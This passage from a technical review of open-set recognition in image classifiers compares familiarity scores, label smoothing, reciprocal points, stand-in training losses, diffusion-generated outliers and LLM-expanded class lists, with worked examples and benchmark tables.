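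Lang and colleagues also compared three familiarity scores on groups of five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Besides MLS, they used the distance to the nearest training image in feature space and a score based on how much the networks disagree:

S(x) = − Σ_m KL(p̄ ‖ p_m)

Here p_m is the set of class probabilities from network m, p̄ is the average of p_m over the networks, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions it compares are identical.

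For unknown birds in a known genus, AUROC was 70.1% with MLS, 67.0% with disagreement and 64.1% with the nearest-image distance. MLS was still the best of the three up to six steps, but disagreement was better for plants and fungi, probably because the five networks predict different classes for a mushroom but the same known gull for an unknown gull. A developer who tests only on mushrooms could therefore choose a score that is worse at detecting unknown gulls.

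Performance also dropped from six steps to seven, although the plants at seven steps are the most distant relatives of birds. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appear in the background of the training photographs, which would make them look familiar.

### Smoothing labels image by image

Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% for the right class with a slightly lower one and shares the remainder among all the classes. With C classes and a coefficient ε, the target is

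y′ = (1 − ε) y + ε/C

so with three classes and ε = 0.3, a dog's target is 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for each of the others. Vaze and colleagues' training recipe used the same ε for every image. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, vary it.

Bahavan and colleagues work with contrastive and related losses, which pull each image towards its own class in feature space and spread the images or classes apart. They prove that, in the four losses they studied, smoothing changes only the pull, which weakens as ε increases.

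Their method sets the pull for each image separately. Let u be the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the right one. The coefficient for that image is

ε_i = 2ε · sigmoid(−|α| u)

where α controls how strongly ε_i varies. With ε = 0.2 and |α| = 3, a clear dog with probabilities of 0.95 for "dog" and 0.03 for the runner-up has u = −0.92 and ε_i = 0.38. An ambiguous dog with 0.45 for "dog" and 0.50 for "frog" has u = 0.05 and ε_i = 0.19. The ambiguous dog therefore gets the stronger pull, which should make the clusters more compact and leave more room between them for unknown images.

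That reasoning comes from open-space risk and has the same weakness with unknown images that land inside a known cluster.

Bahavan and colleagues tested the method on the bird, aircraft and car collections of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The table shows AUROC in percent, using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score and averaged over three runs. The underlying training method is SpHOR, generally the strongest of the four they tried.

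| Smoothing | Birds, Easy | Birds, Hard | Aircraft, Easy | Aircraft, Hard | Cars, Easy | Cars, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every image | 80.8 | 72.2 | 84.4 | 78.0 | 90.3 | 81.4 |
| Set for each image | 81.8 | 72.6 | 84.6 | 77.9 | 90.9 | 81.6 |

The gains are small, and in all three collections they are smaller for the Hard classes than for the Easy ones. For Hard aircraft, AUROC fell slightly. The changes on the Hard classes are no larger, or barely larger, than the ordinary variation between runs.

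The paper's headline gain of up to 4.7% is a relative increase in the open-set classification rate (OSCR) of a weaker training method on Hard aircraft, from 64.5% to 67.5%. Bahavan and colleagues chose α using images from other collections as the unknown classes. This avoids tuning on the test classes, but a value that works when a bird classifier's unknowns are cars may not be the best one when they are similar birds.

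The results also support the point about scores. With SpHOR and fixed smoothing, MLS did better than MSP on Easy birds (82.2% against 80.8%) but worse on Hard birds (70.9% against 72.2%).

### Learning what a class is not

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, change the features in another way. Most methods represent a class by typical examples of it. Theirs gives each class k a set of "reciprocal points" P_k, which represent everything that is *not* in the class. The further an image is from the points for "not a cat", the more probable "cat" becomes:

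p(k | x) = exp(γ d(x, P_k)) / Σ_j exp(γ d(x, P_j))

Here d is the average squared distance to the points and γ is a constant. A second loss term keeps each class at a limited, learned distance from its points. The known classes should then end up around the edge of the feature space, with unknown images in the middle.

The network still has to learn what "not a bighorn" means from the other known classes. If those are tabby cats and hogs, the points for "not a bighorn" lie near images without horns. An ox is then as far from those points as a bighorn is, so the network may accept the ox as a bighorn. ARPL+CS, which Vaze and colleagues retrained, is a later method based on the same idea.

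### Training on stand-ins

A more direct remedy is to show the network examples of things to reject. Dhamija and colleagues used images from real classes outside the known ones. The traditional way is to give these images an extra output of their own, called a background class, but this forces very different objects into one region of feature space. Their entropic open-set loss instead asks the network to give every known class the same probability. For a stand-in image, the loss is

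L = −(1/C) Σ_c log p_c

where C is the number of known classes, and for a known image it is the usual cross-entropy. A stand-in may share features with a known class under this loss, as long as its logits end up equal. One way to achieve that is a feature vector of length zero. After training on digits with Latin letters as stand-ins, the average length was 50 for digits and 1.5 for unknown characters.

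The Objectosphere loss directly penalizes long feature vectors for stand-ins and short ones for known images. For an image with feature vector z, the added penalty is ‖z‖² if the image is a stand-in, and (ξ − ‖z‖)² if it is a known image and ‖z‖ is below a chosen minimum ξ.

Dhamija and colleagues tested these losses with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. They used half of the broad categories of CIFAR-100 as stand-ins and tested on the other half. They also tested on photographs of house numbers. The table gives the percentage of known images that the network accepted and labelled correctly when it accepted 1% of the unknown ones.

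| Training | Other half of CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 23.4 | 46.0 |
| Extra background class | 34.3 | 48.0 |
| Entropic open-set loss | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| Objectosphere loss | 36.0 | 50.7 |
| Objectosphere loss, MSP multiplied by vector length | 43.3 | 54.5 |

Stand-ins helped more with the unknown CIFAR-100 classes, which, like the stand-ins, are pictures of objects and animals. Training with the entropic loss did worse than training without stand-ins when the unknown images were house numbers.

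### Stand-ins that are too easy or too close

The choice of stand-ins for unknown classes can matter more than the choice of loss. Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit classifier with letters as stand-ins made it robust to CIFAR photographs, but training it with CIFAR photographs did not make it robust to letters.

This follows from the loss. In the earlier toy classifier for birds, dogs and cars, a teapot that activates none of the features has three logits of 0, so each class gets a third of the probability. The entropic loss is then 1.10, its lowest possible value, so training on this teapot changes nothing. The toy goat has a dog logit of 5.0 and zeros for the other two classes, which gives a loss of 3.35. Training can lower that loss only by changing how the network responds to the goat's legs and fur.

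A stand-in can also be too similar to a known class. Suppose half of the images with a certain feature vector are real dogs and half are stand-ins. The dogs have a target of 100% for "dog", and the stand-ins have a target of one third for each class. The network gives them all the same output, and the loss is lowest at the average of the two targets, which is 67% for "dog" and 17% for each of the others. With an MSP threshold of 0.8, the classifier rejects the real dogs along with the stand-ins.

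A useful stand-in for an unknown class therefore shares many features with a known class but differs in at least one that the network can learn. Photographs of goats would qualify, but goats would no longer be an unknown class once the network had trained on them. Researchers have tried to generate images to stand in for classes that nobody has thought of.

### Generated stand-ins

In 2018, Neal and colleagues proposed training on counterfactual images, which look like the training images but belong to none of the known classes. Their published AUROC on TinyImageNet, which Qu and colleagues reproduce, was 58.6%, barely above the 57.7% that early papers reported for MSP. DIAS, from 2022, generates simulated unknowns for training that range from easy to hard. It reached 73.1% on the same benchmark, still ten points below Vaze and colleagues' well-trained plain classifier.

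Better image generators allow closer control over the images they produce. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) introduces SONA, a method that replaces the object in a real photograph of a known class while keeping much of the scene. SONA uses Stable Diffusion, a model that creates images by removing noise step by step.

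SONA adds noise to the photograph up to a randomly chosen step and then uses the model to remove it. To find the object, it compares the model's noise predictions with and without the class name. The predictions differ most where the image content depends on the class and least in the background. While removing the noise, SONA steers the object region away from the old class and towards a new one, and the background towards the original. In one example, it turns a barn into an airliner.

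The amount of noise determines how closely the stand-in resembles the original image. Too little noise leaves the image almost identical to the original, so the network would learn to reject known objects. If there is too much, the background changes along with the object, and the stand-in becomes too easy to distinguish from known objects. When Yoon and colleagues steered the whole image in the same way instead of treating the object and background separately, the outcome depended heavily on the amount of noise.

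The test of SONA used 200 ImageNet classes as the known classes. The classifier learned to give the stand-ins for unknowns equal probabilities for every known class, as with the entropic loss. A further loss term reduced the information shared between the features of each stand-in and those of its source photograph. The near unknowns came from the SSB-hard and NINCO datasets. The table gives average AUROC in percent. VOS, NPOS and DreamOOD are earlier methods that generate stand-ins as features or images, and outlier exposure trains on real photographs of other objects.

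| Method | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, no stand-ins | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 84.8 | 89.0 |
| VOS | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| NPOS | 79.4 | 94.5 |
| DreamOOD | 80.6 | 92.3 |
| SONA | 88.4 | 95.9 |

VOS, NPOS and DreamOOD all did better than MSP on far unknowns and worse on near ones, as you would expect if the artificial unknowns they trained on were too easy. SONA improved on MSP by 5.0 points on near unknowns. Under the normal model, that gain would lower the share of near unknowns that pass a threshold accepting 95% of known images from about 61% to 48%.

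Yoon and colleagues' claim that SONA greatly reduces the gap between near and far unknowns is true in comparison with NPOS and DreamOOD, but not with MSP. The gap is 7.5 points for SONA and 6.8 for MSP, because SONA improved the results on far unknowns even more than those on near ones.

Keeping the background close to the original seems to matter more than the choice of new class. Without the step that steers the background towards the original, SONA reached 84.6% on near unknowns, 3.8 points less than the full method. Using class names close in meaning to the known ones gave 88.4%, and using distant ones gave 87.3%. Even when the new object is as different as an airliner in place of a barn, the network can't reject it by looking at the field around it.

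### Adding the names of similar classes

Qu and colleagues add more labels for an image to match and leave the networks unchanged. Their method, LMC, combines four pretrained models and works as follows for each known class.

1. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) describes the visual features of every class on the list. It then picks out the features that distinguish one class from the rest and names other classes that share them. For "ladybug", it suggested the tortoise beetle and the ladybird spider.
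2. The new names join the list, and ChatGPT answers the same questions again, for up to three rounds. Because the list now includes the tortoise beetle, the features that set a ladybug apart are different ones, and they lead to further names. At the end, ChatGPT also adds some classes that are unlike the known ones.
3. ChatGPT writes ten descriptions of scenes for every class on the list, and the image generator DALL-E draws them. CLIP checks each picture against the names. If a picture of a tortoise beetle matches "ladybug" better, ChatGPT rewrites the description to bring out the beetle, and DALL-E tries again.
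4. When a test image arrives, CLIP compares it with all the names, and DINO compares it with all the generated pictures.

Each comparison gives a set of probabilities over the whole list. LMC mixes them and takes the largest value among the known classes as the familiarity score:

S(x) = max over known k of [0.6 × p_CLIP(k) + 0.4 × p_DINO(k)]

The added classes never appear as answers. They only take probability away from the known ones, which makes horns or wings less decisive.

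Made-up logits for CLIP alone illustrate the effect on the aircraft. If CLIP gives the aircraft logits of 4 for "bird", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "frog", the probability of "bird" is 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.94, and the classifier accepts the aircraft as a bird. If ChatGPT has added "aeroplane" and CLIP gives that label a logit of 6, the probability of "bird" drops to 54.6 / 461.7 = 0.12, and the classifier rejects the aircraft.

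Now suppose ChatGPT listed "kite" and "bat" but not "aeroplane". If the aircraft scores 3 and 2 for these, the probability of "bird" falls to 54.6 / 85.8 = 0.64. Whether that is low enough to reject the aircraft as unknown depends on the threshold. If nothing on the list resembles an aircraft, the probability stays close to 0.94.

Added names can also cause false rejections. A distant bird that is only a dark shape against the sky might score 4 for both "bird" and "aeroplane". Adding "aeroplane" then lowers its score from 0.94 to 0.48, so the classifier may reject a real bird. Training on stand-ins that are too close to the known classes can cause the same error.

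Qu and colleagues tested how much LMC helps when ChatGPT's list lacks the unknown class's name. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, they compared LMC with the same CLIP and DINO models without any added classes. AUROC rose from 83.5% to 93.1% for unknown classes whose names were on the list, but only from 83.6% to 86.5% for the others. At most 6 of the 180 unknown classes were on the list in any split, so LMC's average over all of them, 86.7%, mostly reflects classes whose names were missing.

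Detection improved even without the right name, so related names do help. The gain also depends on how ChatGPT compiles the list. When Qu and colleagues asked for similar classes in a single question, without the intermediate steps and repeated rounds, AUROC was 84.1%, only 0.6 points above the baseline. An earlier test of vision-language models found that adding many extra names made detection worse, so the benefit seems to come from the names' relevance rather than their number.

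The random splits of TinyImageNet don't separate similar unknown classes from dissimilar ones, so they can't show how LMC performs on the hardest cases. The method should work best on common objects such as aircraft and goats, because a language model can name them and CLIP has probably seen them. An undescribed species has no name to add, so at most the names of its relatives could help the method distinguish it from the known class.

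### Whether the gains survive equal training

Vaze and colleagues retrained ARPL+CS and a plain classifier, and their results suggest that many purpose-built methods look better only because researchers trained the baseline less well. This objection applies to any table that compares a new method with baseline results copied from earlier work.

LMC beats DIAS, an older method, by 13.6 points on TinyImageNet, but CLIP and DINO without any added names already beat DIAS by 10.4 points. The 3.2 points that the names add are a fairer estimate of what Qu and colleagues' idea contributes.

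The objection applies less to the experiments by Lang and colleagues, who trained every network for 100 passes on the same images. The penalty left accuracy almost unchanged, so the gain can't come from a better closed-set classifier. It is unclear whether the gain would persist with a stronger training recipe. On TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues started with 100 passes, and training longer with label smoothing and other changes added 13.4 points of AUROC. The bird collection has many more images, so networks trained on it may have less to gain from such changes, but even a few points would exceed the 1.9 points that the penalty added.

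Bahavan and colleagues also kept the training identical with and without their method, but their absolute results are well below those of Vaze and colleagues' plain classifier. With MLS as the score, SpHOR with smoothing set for each image reached 71.5% on Hard birds, while the plain classifier reached 79.3%. SpHOR was also less accurate on the known birds, at 77.3% against 86.2%.

Both studies used a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs of places, but one pretrained it with labels and the other without, and the later training also differed. The comparison therefore can't show that SpHOR is a worse method, only that differences in training can change results on these birds by about eight points. Setting the smoothing for each image improved them by 0.6 points.

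SONA provides the best evidence against the objection that such gains come from better classification of the known classes. Yoon and colleagues report an ablation that uses the same network throughout and the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. AUROC on near unknowns was 82.5% without stand-ins, 87.2% with them, and 88.4% with the added term that separates each stand-in from its source. Accuracy on the known classes was 86.4% for the plain classifier and 86.6% for SONA, so better classification can explain almost none of the gain in AUROC.

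SONA has a source of information that the plain classifier lacks, because it uses Stable Diffusion, which learned from a huge collection of captioned images. SONA took the names for its new objects from the other 800 of ImageNet's 1,000 usual classes. Neither SSB-hard nor NINCO contains any of those 1,000, so the classifier did not train on images made from the names of its test classes. It may still have benefited from images of closely related classes, as networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k do.
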